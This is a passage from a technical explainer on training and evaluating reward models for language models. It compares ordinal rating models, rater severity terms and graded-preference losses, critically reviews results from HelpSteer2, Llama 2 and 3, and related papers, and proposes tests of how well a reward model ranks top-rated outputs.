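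Lowering the cap artificially gives a partial check on the model's scores above the real cap. A developer can change every 4 to a 3, refit the model with 3 as the cap, and see whether it still scores the outputs that originally got a 4 above those that got a 3. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its scores above the real cap. If it does, the model has extrapolated correctly by one step, though the next step could still go wrong. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a study of health questionnaires, concludes that choosing a measure without a ceiling is better than repairing the data afterwards. For a reward model, a few hundred comparisons between top-rated outputs would provide such a measure.

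### Raters with different thresholds

So far every rater has had the same thresholds. The simplest way to allow for strict and lenient raters is to give each rater j a severity c_j that shifts all the thresholds:

P(rating ≤ k) = σ(t(k) + c_j − r)

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) uses a model of this form, with a normally distributed shift for each participant. The normal distribution regularises the shifts. Without it, a participant who gave only top ratings would have an infinitely low estimated severity.

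Suppose a lenient rater's thresholds are 1.5 points lower than in the bread example and a strict rater's are 1.5 points higher. These are their expected ratings:

| Rater | Answer A | Answer B | Information kept about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4.90 | 4.96 | 9% |
| Strict | 4.01 | 4.47 | 74% |

If the lenient rater scores A and the strict rater scores B, A gets the higher rating even though it is the worse answer. If both raters score both answers, the averages are 4.46 for A and 4.71 for B, which is the right order. But averaging weights the raters equally, even though the lenient one can hardly tell the answers apart. Near the top of the scale, the strict rater's label carries almost nine times as much information about B as the lenient rater's.

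Fitting one set of thresholds to a mixture of such raters adds their differences in severity to the noise. Severity shifts of 1.5 points in either direction raise the standard deviation of the noise by about 30%, so a true gap of one point is estimated as roughly 0.77. Fitting a separate severity for each rater avoids this, as long as raters share some outputs or receive them at random.

Some raters differ in more than severity. The experts who rated Chinese paintings, for example, differed widely in how often they used the ends of the scale, which no single shift could explain. Such raters need separate thresholds, which take more ratings to estimate. A sensible compromise is to pull each rater's thresholds towards the group average, less strongly for raters with a lot of data.

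AI raters have severities too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted a related model to hate-speech ratings by people and by nine language models. For comment n, question i and rater j, it is

log[P(k) / P(k−1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ the difficulty of the question, α the rater's severity and τ_k the threshold between neighbouring categories. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human did. Merely reversing the order of the questions lowered one model's odds of choosing the next category up by a factor of 1.84. A dataset that mixes human and AI ratings therefore needs a severity term at least as much as one with only human ratings.

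This model also allows thresholds to be in the wrong order, which happens when some category is not the most likely choice at any level of θ. Sachdeva and Boudol found this on the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation, even though the models agreed closely on the violence question (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). The ordered logit model would have hidden the problem because it forces its thresholds into order. The usual remedy is to merge categories.

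### Predicting a distribution over scores

The ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM), from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), predicts how likely each score from 1 to 9 is. It asks a language model to rate a response and reads off the probabilities the model assigns to the nine digits. The reward is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities.

OPRM outputs a probability for each score, but it learns from comparisons. Its loss is the negative log of the probability that a score drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of an 8, while the rejected response has a 30% chance of a 9 and a 70% chance of an 8. The chosen response scores higher only when it gets a 9 and the other gets an 8. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so the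 loss is 0.87. If both responses were certain to get a 9, the probability would be zero and the loss infinite. Training therefore separates the scores of two excellent responses, but only if someone has compared them.

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 comparisons. On four benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2%, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the older models in the comparison. Much of that lead may come from the underlying language model. When the team trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy was 1.1 to 2.1 points lower. That gap is a better estimate of what the method adds. Using the most likely digit instead of the weighted average lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced many ties.

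A variant of OPRM also uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", and trains the model to score good responses between 7 and 9. When both responses in a pair are good, training moves the winner's score towards 9 and the loser's towards 7. With labels mostly from GPT-4o, the 32-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly, to 73.9%. In a role-play test with expert labels, the variant scored 70.2%, compared with 68.1% for plain OPRM and 67.9% for a Bradley-Terry model that gave more weight to pairs with different quality labels.

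None of these tests used data clustered at the top. The closest was a set of 100 good and 100 bad responses, where the variant put most good ones between 7 and 9. This shows that the variant can separate good from bad, but not that it can rank the good ones.

### Learning from the order of ratings

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that learns from single ratings. It was designed for simulated robots, so the rated outputs are recordings of movement. Each training step draws one recording from every rating category and ranks them by predicted reward. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three recordings have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. R4 smooths the ranking slightly so that gradients can pass through it.

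An earlier method, RbRL, pulls the scores of all recordings with the same rating towards one value, much as squared error does, but R4 does not. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with noise-free ratings, R4's solutions are exactly the reward functions that score every higher-rated recording above every lower-rated one. Two answers rated 5 can therefore have any scores above those of the answers rated 4. This means R4 doesn't flatten the top category, but it doesn't learn the order within it either. Ranks also don't measure the size of the gaps between answers.

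In simulations on three robot tasks, policies trained with R4 learned faster or ended with better results than those trained with RbRL. Eight people then rated recordings for two tasks, a robot arm and a hopping robot. They chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 categories, and some categories contained a single recording. The team trained separate reward models for each person, which avoids mixing harsh and lenient raters. On the hopping task, policies trained with R4 scored 1,410 on average, against 724 for RbRL.

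R4 hasn't been tested on ratings clustered at the top either. The simulated datasets for comparing the two losses had equal numbers of examples in each category, and the human ratings were uneven in different ways for different people. R4 draws equally from all categories, so when ratings cluster, the model may memorise the few examples in the rare categories. If 70% of outputs have a 5 and 2% have a 1, training uses each output rated 1 about 35 times as often as each output rated 5.

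For a team whose ratings cluster at the maximum, the most useful idea in R4 may be its flexible scale. Participants could add a category when a recording fell outside the range they had used so far, and the loss needs no preset boundaries between categories. A rater who has given too many 5s could start giving 6s to the best new outputs. The old 5s would still cover a wide range of quality, so the team would need to re-rate some of them before treating a 6 as better than every earlier 5.

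## Fitting comparisons that say how much better

Comparisons avoid the problem of scores clustering at the top, and raters can make them more informative by saying how much better the winner is. According to Lambert's textbook, the most common practice is to discard this information before training and keep only which response won. Some teams include it in the loss instead, but there is no standard way to do this.

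### Two pairs and five losses

In the bread example, suppose a rater finds answer B "slightly better" than answer A. The same rater finds B "much better" than a third answer, which wrongly recommends the fridge because cold keeps bread soft. The reward model currently puts B one point ahead in both pairs. If d is the winner's score minus the loser's, the five main losses are

```
plain Bradley-Terry:  −log σ(d)
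margin:               −log σ(d − m)
scaled:               −m · log σ(d)
soft label:           −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)
ordered logit:        −log[σ(t_upper − d) − σ(t_lower − d)]
```

In both the margin and the scaled loss, m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". For the soft label, p takes example values from *Beyond Binary Preferences*, 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better". The ordered logit model learns its thresholds, but the ones used here are invented: a tie lies between −0.5 and 0.5, "slightly better" between 0.5 and 1.5, "better" between 1.5 and 3, and "much better" above 3.

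| Loss when B leads by one point | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Soft label | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ordered logit | 1.41 | 2.13 |

Training depends more on how the loss changes with the gap than on the size of the loss. The next table gives the push on the gap, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. A negative push narrows the gap.

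| Push on the gap | "Slightly better", gap of 1 | "Slightly better", gap of 3 | "Much better", gap of 1 | "Much better", gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Soft label | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Ordered logit | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Plain Bradley-Terry assumes that raters differ only in which answer they pick, so it treats the two pairs identically.

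The margin loss treats each label as a lower limit, much as the Tobit model treats a top rating. It assumes that a rater who says "much better" means a gap of at least about 3. For that label, the margin and ordered logit losses are the same because the last threshold in the example equals the margin. For "slightly better", the margin loss keeps widening the gap because it sets no upper limit, whereas ordered logit strongly narrows a gap of 3.

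The scaled loss counts one "much better" vote as three "slightly better" votes. If one rater finds A much better and two find B slightly better, it puts A ahead by log(3/2), or 0.41 points, while plain Bradley-Terry puts B ahead by 0.69. The extra weight makes sense if strong preferences are more reliable or matter more to users. Like the plain loss, the scaled loss sets no target for the gap between two scores, so it keeps widening the gap as long as the labels agree.

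Using the soft label means assuming that a fixed share of raters would agree with each kind of label. If those shares are 75% and 95%, the fitted reward gaps are 1.10 and 2.94. The theorem that graded feedback is less noisy than yes/no feedback uses this soft-label loss. The loss gives the right gaps only if the assumed shares are right.

Ordered logit assumes that the rater perceives the true gap with logistic noise and picks the category that the perceived gap falls in. Of the five, only ordered logit predicts how often raters will use each label, so whoever collects the ratings can compare its predictions with the data.

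Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and gave two arguments for it. First, they argue that the margin loss can move a model away from correct predictions, because a correctly ordered pair can still have a loss of 2.13. That can't happen through the pair itself, since the margin loss always pushes the winner further ahead, but it might happen through other pairs with similar features. Their second argument is more convincing. Raters make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, and the scaled loss gives slight preferences the least weight.

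That weighting has a drawback when most responses are good, because slight preferences are then what separates them. I estimate from the published label distribution that pairs labeled "slightly better" make up 43% of the training pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference but receive only 24% of the total weight.

### When the strength adds information

The Fisher information formula for ratings, (1 − Σp³)/3, also works for graded comparisons under the ordered logit model. The p are now the chances of the seven possible labels, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". This table uses the same invented thresholds:

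| True gap | Information, winner only | Information, winner and strength | Winner-only labels worth 100 graded ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.322 | 129 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.319 | 162 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.281 | 621 |

With a gap of 3, about 95% of raters pick the same winner, but they still vary in how strongly they prefer it, and this variation helps estimate the gap. When two answers are equally good, recording the strength of preference adds only 29% more information. Graded labels therefore help least with the close pairs that become common as a policy improves, but they are still worth collecting if they take raters almost no extra time.

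A plain Bradley-Terry model can also learn the size of a gap without strength labels, from how often raters choose the same side. If raters prefer the correct answer in 95% of comparisons between an answer with a factual error and one without, the model learns a reward gap of about 3. Learning the gap this way takes many comparisons of the same kind, so strength labels should help most in small datasets.

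### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta tested two sets of margins for Llama 2's helpfulness reward model. The large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better or unsure", and the small ones were a third of that. These are the accuracies on held-out pairs:

| Rater's preference | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
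| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Margins helped most with pairs that were already easy. Using large margins instead of small ones made almost no difference overall and lowered accuracy on the closest pairs by 0.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found a similarly small gain on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons. They had GPT-4 judge how strong each preference was, and training with margins based on its judgements raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%.

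The margins also pushed Llama 2's reward scores towards the extremes and split them into two groups, more clearly so with the larger margins. This is probably because training requires a wide gap for every strong preference, which moves clear winners up and clear losers down until few responses are left in between. This separates good responses from bad ones but doesn't spread out the good ones. Meta's team noted that reinforcement-learning algorithms can be sensitive to such changes in the rewards and suggested more work on calibration.

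For Llama 3, Meta went back to the loss without a margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the margin improved results less as the data grew. This fits the idea that a large dataset already shows how big the gaps are. Meta was also removing pairs with similar responses before training, so the remaining labels varied less in strength and a margin could add less information.

### A matched comparison of losses

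Wang and colleagues also tried the margin and scaled losses when they compared ratings with comparisons on RewardBench. They trained Llama 3.1 70B in each case. The last column is for the category that compares good responses with great ones.

| Training | RewardBench | Good against great |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% |
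| Margin | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Squared error, then plain | 92.7% | 82.9% |
| Squared error, then margin | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Squared error, then scaled | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% | 85.7% |

The scaled loss did best among the comparison losses, both when training from scratch and after training on ratings. Its low weight on slight preferences didn't seem to hurt, since it also beat the plain loss at separating good from great. For the last row, the team moved the model's weights further in the direction they had changed between the squared-error stage and the scaled stage.

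All of these differences are small. If all 2,985 tasks counted equally, a score of about 92.5% would have a standard error of half a point. The real score averages four categories of different sizes, so its error is probably somewhat larger. The models answered the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them more precise, but the 0.3-point gap between the scaled loss and squared error is still too small to show which is better. The 1.2-point gap between the scaled and plain losses is better evidence of a real difference, though not conclusive.

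The team also used RewardBench to choose which models to report. For each comparison loss, it tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints per rate, and kept the checkpoint with the highest score. For the extrapolation, it tried nearly 30 step sizes. Picking the best of so many similar models would raise the score a little even if extrapolation did nothing, so the last 0.4 points are weak evidence that it helps. When the team removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench and retrained, the score fell by the same amount, from 93.7% to 93.3%.

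Training on ratings first and comparisons second seems to work because the comparisons contain information that the ratings lack. When the team made pairs out of the helpfulness ratings and used those in the second stage, the score was 92.9%, no better than after the first stage, whereas with real comparisons it was 93.7%. This fits the finding that raters often prefer one of two equally rated responses, though the gap is again less than a percentage point.

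The choice of loss made even less difference when the team trained policies with DPO. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. The 95% confidence intervals extended almost three points in each direction.

### Learning the thresholds

The margins, multipliers and soft labels described above come from someone's guess about what the labels mean. *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces the guess with an ordered logit model that learns its thresholds during training. The model needs six thresholds for three strengths in each direction plus a tie. Its symmetric version assumes that "A is much better" and "B is much better" mean equally large gaps, so it learns only three thresholds and mirrors them.

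The paper also tests an asymmetric version, because people may endorse a response more cautiously than they criticise one. That reasoning doesn't fit comparisons well, since "A is much better than B" also means "B is much worse than A". Any real asymmetry would have to come from which response the rater saw first. The symmetric version did better in most tests.

The model can reduce its loss without learning anything about the responses. In the bread example, "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model predicts a gap of 1, right in the middle. If we multiply all scores and thresholds by the same number, every predicted label stays the same, but the loss falls:

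| Multiplier | Range for "slightly better" | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 5 to 15 | 10 | 0.01 |

The paper proves that if the model puts every training pair in the right category, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite solution is best. Real labels are too inconsistent for the model to get every pair right unless it memorises them, which a large model can do over several passes through a small dataset. In the experiments, the thresholds did keep growing. Plain Bradley-Terry has the same weakness, since multiplying all scores by ten also lowers its loss when every winner scores higher than its loser.

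The remedy adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. In the table, that sum is 23 in the first row and 92 in the second, so the penalty rises quickly with the multiplier. Limiting the thresholds also limits the scores. The thresholds settled early with λ at 1 but moved in sudden steps with λ at 0.1. The team avoided checkpoints from periods when the thresholds were shifting because the scores were unstable. The best λ lay between 0.1 and 5 and varied by model and dataset, so the method still needs some manual tuning.

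The labels don't quite match the model, either. The zeros in HelpSteer2-Preference are averages of conflicting votes, but the count of 8,677 training pairs implies that the team kept them and treated them as ties. The middle category therefore partly measures disagreement, and the learned thresholds describe the averaged labels better than they describe any individual rater's judgments.

### Predicting the strength of a preference

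On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric model predicted the exact label for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. The team compared these results with those of reward models it had trained with the older losses and given thresholds afterwards. I calculated the first row of the table, which shows what always guessing "tie" would achieve, from the label distribution that Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

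| Method | Average error, in levels | Exact | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "tie" | 1.40 | 22% | 55% |
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds added later | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Ordered logit | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |

All three older methods did worse than always guessing "tie". *Beyond Binary Preferences* concludes that a model must learn scores and thresholds together, but there is a simpler explanation. The team fitted the added thresholds on the same pairs the reward models had already trained on five times. A model's score gaps on pairs it has memorised are usually too large, so thresholds that suit those pairs will be wrong for new ones. Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models overfit this data after a single pass. A fair test would fit the added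 thresholds on pairs the reward model hadn't seen.

Ordered logit beats the constant guess if the labels record which response the rater saw first. The paper isn't entirely clear about whether they do, because its formula for adding thresholds subtracts the loser's score from the winner's. If the test labels were also arranged with the winner first, always guessing "slightly better" would be exactly right for about 33% of pairs and within one level for 83%, which would beat the trained model. Anyone repeating the test should also report the accuracy of a constant guess.

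The paper's main text gives higher figures, about 55% exact and 85% within one level, but these come from the validation set of HelpSteer3, while the 29.7% and 72.5% come from HelpSteer2. Both sets of figures are for the symmetric model built on Llama 3.1 8B. HelpSteer3 has more training data, which may explain part of the difference, and its label distribution may also be easier to guess. For a dataset of 7,000 to 9,000 pairs, the lower figures are the better guide. On its HelpSteer2 training pairs, the model predicted 60.2% of labels exactly, about twice the rate on new pairs, so it had memorised a good deal of the training data.

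A prediction can also be within one level without picking the right winner, because "tie" is one level away from a slight preference in either direction.

### Where simpler losses win

A reward model mainly has to rank responses correctly, so how accurately it ranks them matters more than how accurately it predicts labels. The team trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on each dataset. The table gives the average RewardBench score for each combination of model and dataset. The last row is for RM-Bench, a newer benchmark that tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and score responses without favoring superficial style.

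| Base model and data | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordered logit, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
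| Average on RewardBench | 75.4% | 76.8% | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Average on RM-Bench | 62.8% | 62.0% | 59.9% | 63.8% |

Ordered logit has the best average on both benchmarks, but it leads the best simple loss by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. With Mistral, the scaled loss scored highest on both datasets. With Zephyr on HelpSteer2, the soft label scored highest, almost four points above ordered logit, which tied with the margin loss for last.

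The team trained each model only once, so it's hard to tell which of these differences are real, but an experiment on label noise gives a rough idea. The team retrained Llama on HelpSteer2 after randomly moving a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the training labels one level up or down. Including the run with the original labels, the five RewardBench scores were 84.3%, 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6%, with no trend and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If training runs vary that much by chance, two single runs need to differ by about four points before the difference means much. Ordered logit's lead over the margin loss with Llama on HelpSteer2 is just large enough, but most of the other gaps between the top methods are too small.

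The model ranked responses just as well when every strength label was off by one level. *Beyond Binary Preferences* presents this as a sign of robustness, because learned thresholds can absorb raters' systematic errors. But the shifts were random, up or down with equal probability, so there was no systematic error to absorb. The result could equally mean that the exact strength hardly matters for ranking, since shifting a label by one level never turns a winner into a loser.

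RM-Bench suggests that other problems matter more than the loss. On its hard cases, where the worse response has the more impressive style, only two of the 36 models in the paper did better than chance.

### Smaller errors or smaller scores

*Beyond Binary Preferences* claims that ordered logit makes a reward model's mistakes much smaller. When the plain Bradley-Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 points higher on average. With ordered logit, the average gap was 0.50 points, a fall of 87%. The largest gap fell from about 20 points to about 2.5.

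Most of this fall could come from a change of scale. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed scale unless something limits their growth, and only the ordered logit model had a penalty on its thresholds. If we divide all the plain model's scores by 7.6, its average error becomes 0.50 and its largest error about 2.6, almost exactly the same as for ordered logit. Dividing the scores doesn't change any rankings or correct any mistakes. It wouldn't change the policy either, as long as the developer also divided the drift penalty β by 7.6.

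The plain model's large scores would still mislead anyone who took them literally. A lead of 3.83 means a predicted 98% chance that raters prefer the response, and a lead of 0.50 means 62%, so the plain model was far too confident when it was wrong. The usual fix is to divide its scores by a single number, chosen to minimize loss on held-out pairs. The paper doesn't compare ordered logit with a plain model corrected this way. A scale-free measure would also help, such as the average error divided by the average lead on correctly ranked pairs.

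Rescaling can't explain the drop in errors from 433 to 282. On 2,985 tasks, those counts correspond to accuracies of 85.5% and 90.6%. Oddly, the main results list only 84.3% for the same kind of ordered logit model, though that figure is an average over categories. They also leave out plain Bradley-Terry, so the error count is the paper's only direct evidence that ordered logit beats it.

### Choosing a loss

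The type of label narrows the choice, and the amount of data often settles it.

| Labels | Number of pairs | Loss to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | Any | Plain Bradley-Terry |
| Winner and strength | Up to tens of thousands | Scaled, then symmetric ordered logit |
| Winner and strength | Hundreds of thousands or more | Plain Bradley-Terry |
| Winner, strength and genuine ties | Any | Symmetric ordered logit |
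| Several votes on each pair | Any | Soft label, with the share of votes as p |
| Ratings and comparisons of the same responses | Thousands | A rating loss first, then scaled |

The scaled loss is a reasonable first choice for small datasets because it needs only one extra multiplication and did well in two separate sets of experiments. Ordered logit takes more work, but it did slightly better on average and can use ties, which the scaled loss multiplies by zero. The soft label did worst on average when the values of p were made up. With several votes per pair, p can come from the votes instead, so if two of three raters prefer B, p is 0.67. I wouldn't start with the margin loss, since its gains were small and it can split the scores into two groups.

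The boundary between small and large datasets is a guess. Ordered logit's lead over the scaled loss was about the same on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and Meta saw the benefit of margins fade with well over a million comparisons. A team can look for the boundary in its own data by training with the plain loss and one strength-aware loss on a quarter, half and all of the pairs. If the strength-aware loss's advantage shrinks with each step, the plain loss will soon be enough. Each combination of loss and dataset size needs several runs with different random seeds, because with the variation estimated above, three runs per loss can detect only differences of about 2.5 points or more.

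It's worth first counting how often raters use each strength. When nearly every label is "slightly better", the scaled loss is almost the same as the plain loss, and the other losses have little variation in strength to learn from. The team will then gain more from collecting extra comparisons between its best responses than from changing the loss.

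## Testing whether the reward model can rank the best responses

A reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it ranks excellent responses, because most test sets consist mainly of easy pairs. For example, a test set of 1,000 pairs might have 900 in which one response has an obvious flaw and only 100 in which both responses are excellent.

| Reward model | Good against flawed | Excellent against excellent | All pairs |
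|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 86.0% |
| Y | 88% | 65% | 85.7% |

X has higher overall accuracy than Y, but it ranks pairs of excellent responses no better than chance. Y is the better choice for a policy that rarely makes obvious mistakes.

The outputs in the test set also have to come from the right model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained several reward models to guide the same policy. One that had learned only from the public UltraFeedback responses ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy itself. Another, which had learned only from the policy's outputs, scored 63.0% and 66.0%. A public benchmark would therefore have favoured the wrong one. (The correct rankings came from another reward model, ArmoRM, which stood in for human judgement.)

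### A test with top-rated outputs

A direct test takes a few hundred prompts and some of the raters' time:

1. Choose prompts that the reward model hasn't trained on, and sample several outputs for each from the current policy.
2. Have people rate the outputs, and keep pairs in which both got the top rating. The reward model's own scores should play no part in this choice.
3. Have at least two other people compare each pair in random order and state how strong their preference is.
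4. Calculate the reward model's accuracy at each preference strength.
5. Check whether its score gaps match how often raters agree with it.
6. Let it pick the best of many outputs, and have people judge its picks.

With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 55% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When two reward models are tested on the same 400 pairs, only the pairs where they pick different winners affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points.

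Splitting the results by preference strength matters here, as it did for Llama 2. If a reward model does well on strong preferences among top-rated outputs but performs near chance on slight ones, it has probably learned only to detect flaws that the first raters missed.

Step 5 tests calibration. Suppose that, for 100 top-rated pairs, the score gaps predict a 70% chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring output, but raters prefer it in only 58% of the pairs. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.32, so the gaps are 2.6 times too wide. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, the policy would multiply the higher-scoring output's odds by 5.4 instead of 1.9. The usual fix is to divide all the scores by a single number. This may not work here because, if a developer fits that number to the whole test set, easy pairs mostly determine it, so the top-rated pairs need a separate check.

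For step 6, the reward model can pick the best of 16 outputs to each prompt, and a person compares its pick with one chosen at random from the other 15. A win rate near 50% means the reward model can't improve this policy by selection. Repeating the test with 4 and 64 outputs shows the effect of weaker and stronger selection. If people like the picks from 64 less than those from 16, the reward model is overvaluing something that appears only in rare outputs. With 200 comparisons per setting, a win rate above 57% is good evidence that the picks are better than random ones.

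### How accurate a reward model could be

As with Llama 2's near-ties, disagreement between raters limits the accuracy of even a perfect reward model. Repeated votes give an estimate of the limit. If a share p of raters prefers the more popular output in every pair, two raters agree on a share a = p² + (1 − p)² of pairs, so

p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

If two raters agree on 58% of top-rated pairs, a single rater picks the response most raters prefer 70% of the time, so no reward model can be expected to match more than 70% of single votes.

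If two raters agree on 58% of pairs, a reward model can predict a rater's choice at most 70% of the time. That limit applies when raters split 7:3 on every pair. If they all agree on 16% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, the limit is 58%. A reward model that scores 58% might therefore be as accurate as possible or have a lot left to learn. Collecting ten votes on each of 50 pairs helps to tell these cases apart, because most pairs would split about 7:3 in the first case, while the second would produce a mixture of 10:0 and roughly 5:5 splits.

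### Similar and disputed responses

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of how well scores match human ratings on close responses. They took 50 open-ended prompts with 15 responses each and collected 25 ratings of every response on a 1-to-5 scale. They correlated the average ratings with scores from six reward models, from language models prompted to act as judges, and from a measure of how predictable the text was.

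Across all 750 responses, the reward models' scores had an average correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings. When Jiang and colleagues removed responses with unusually high or low average ratings, the average correlation fell to 0.21 for the remaining 598. They also collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs, and the models' scores matched human preferences less well on pairs that many raters called similar. They attribute this to models training mostly on responses that clearly differ in quality.

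The results for disputed responses depend on the measure of disagreement. Among the 60 responses whose ratings had the highest entropy, the reward models' average correlation was 0.18. Among the 60 where the fewest raters chose the most common rating, it was 0.32, almost the same as for the full set. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.13. Entropy is highest when raters use all five ratings equally often, which makes the average 3. Choosing high-entropy responses therefore tends to select responses with similar average ratings, and that alone can lower a correlation.

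### Range restriction

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Suppose that human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and that a reward model's score equals the human rating plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation is

1/√(1² + 0.75²) = 0.80

Now keep only outputs of similar quality, so that the standard deviation of the ratings is halved. The errors are as large as before, but the correlation falls:

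0.5/√(0.5² + 0.75²) = 0.55

If everything follows a normal distribution, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly also falls, from 80% to 69%. This happens because the differences between outputs are smaller, even though the reward model is no worse at judging any single output.

In general, if the standard deviation shrinks by a factor u, a correlation r becomes

ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

This can account for most of the drop in *Artificial Hivemind*. Removing the outermost fifth of a normal distribution lowers its standard deviation by about 34%, so u is 0.66. The last column shows what the formula then predicts for models that are equally good at judging similar responses.

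| Source of scores | All 750 responses | 598 similar responses | Predicted by range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six reward models | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, rating overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The predictions are rough because the real ratings aren't exactly normal, but they leave little of the drop in correlation to be explained by a special weakness on similar responses. Jiang and colleagues also tried choosing the most similar 40% of responses within each prompt, which lowered the average correlation only to 0.30. With one of their methods, choosing the most similar 40% across all prompts lowered it to 0.10. This difference fits range restriction, because choosing within prompts preserves the differences between prompts. It also suggests that much of the original 0.33 came from differences between prompts,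 which don't help a policy choose between two answers to the same prompt.

You can check whether a reward model gets worse at the top by plotting its scores against average human ratings, fitting a line, and comparing the scatter around the line for all outputs and for the best ones. In the example above, the scatter is 0.75 in both groups. Larger scatter among the best outputs means the model makes bigger mistakes there, and a flatter line means it squeezes their scores together. One group of raters should choose the best outputs and another should supply the ratings for the plot, because some outputs get top ratings by luck.

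The lower accuracy matters even if range restriction explains it. When a policy already writes good answers, the reward model has to rank responses that differ only slightly in quality.

### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

Repeated ratings can also help to estimate how much people would gain from a reward model's choices. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a set of outputs that each have a reward score and at least two human ratings. They then calculate what would happen to the average human rating if high-scoring outputs became more common. For a small shift, the gain is

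gain ≈ A√d + Bd

where d is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. A is √2 times the correlation between scores and human quality, times the standard deviation of human quality. B corrects for the way the gain levels off or speeds up as the shift grows.

Range restriction reduces A by lowering both the correlation and the standard deviation. In the example, A falls from 1.13 to 0.39. At d = 0.10, ignoring B, the gain falls by about two thirds, from 0.36 to 0.12 rating points, even though the reward model is equally good.

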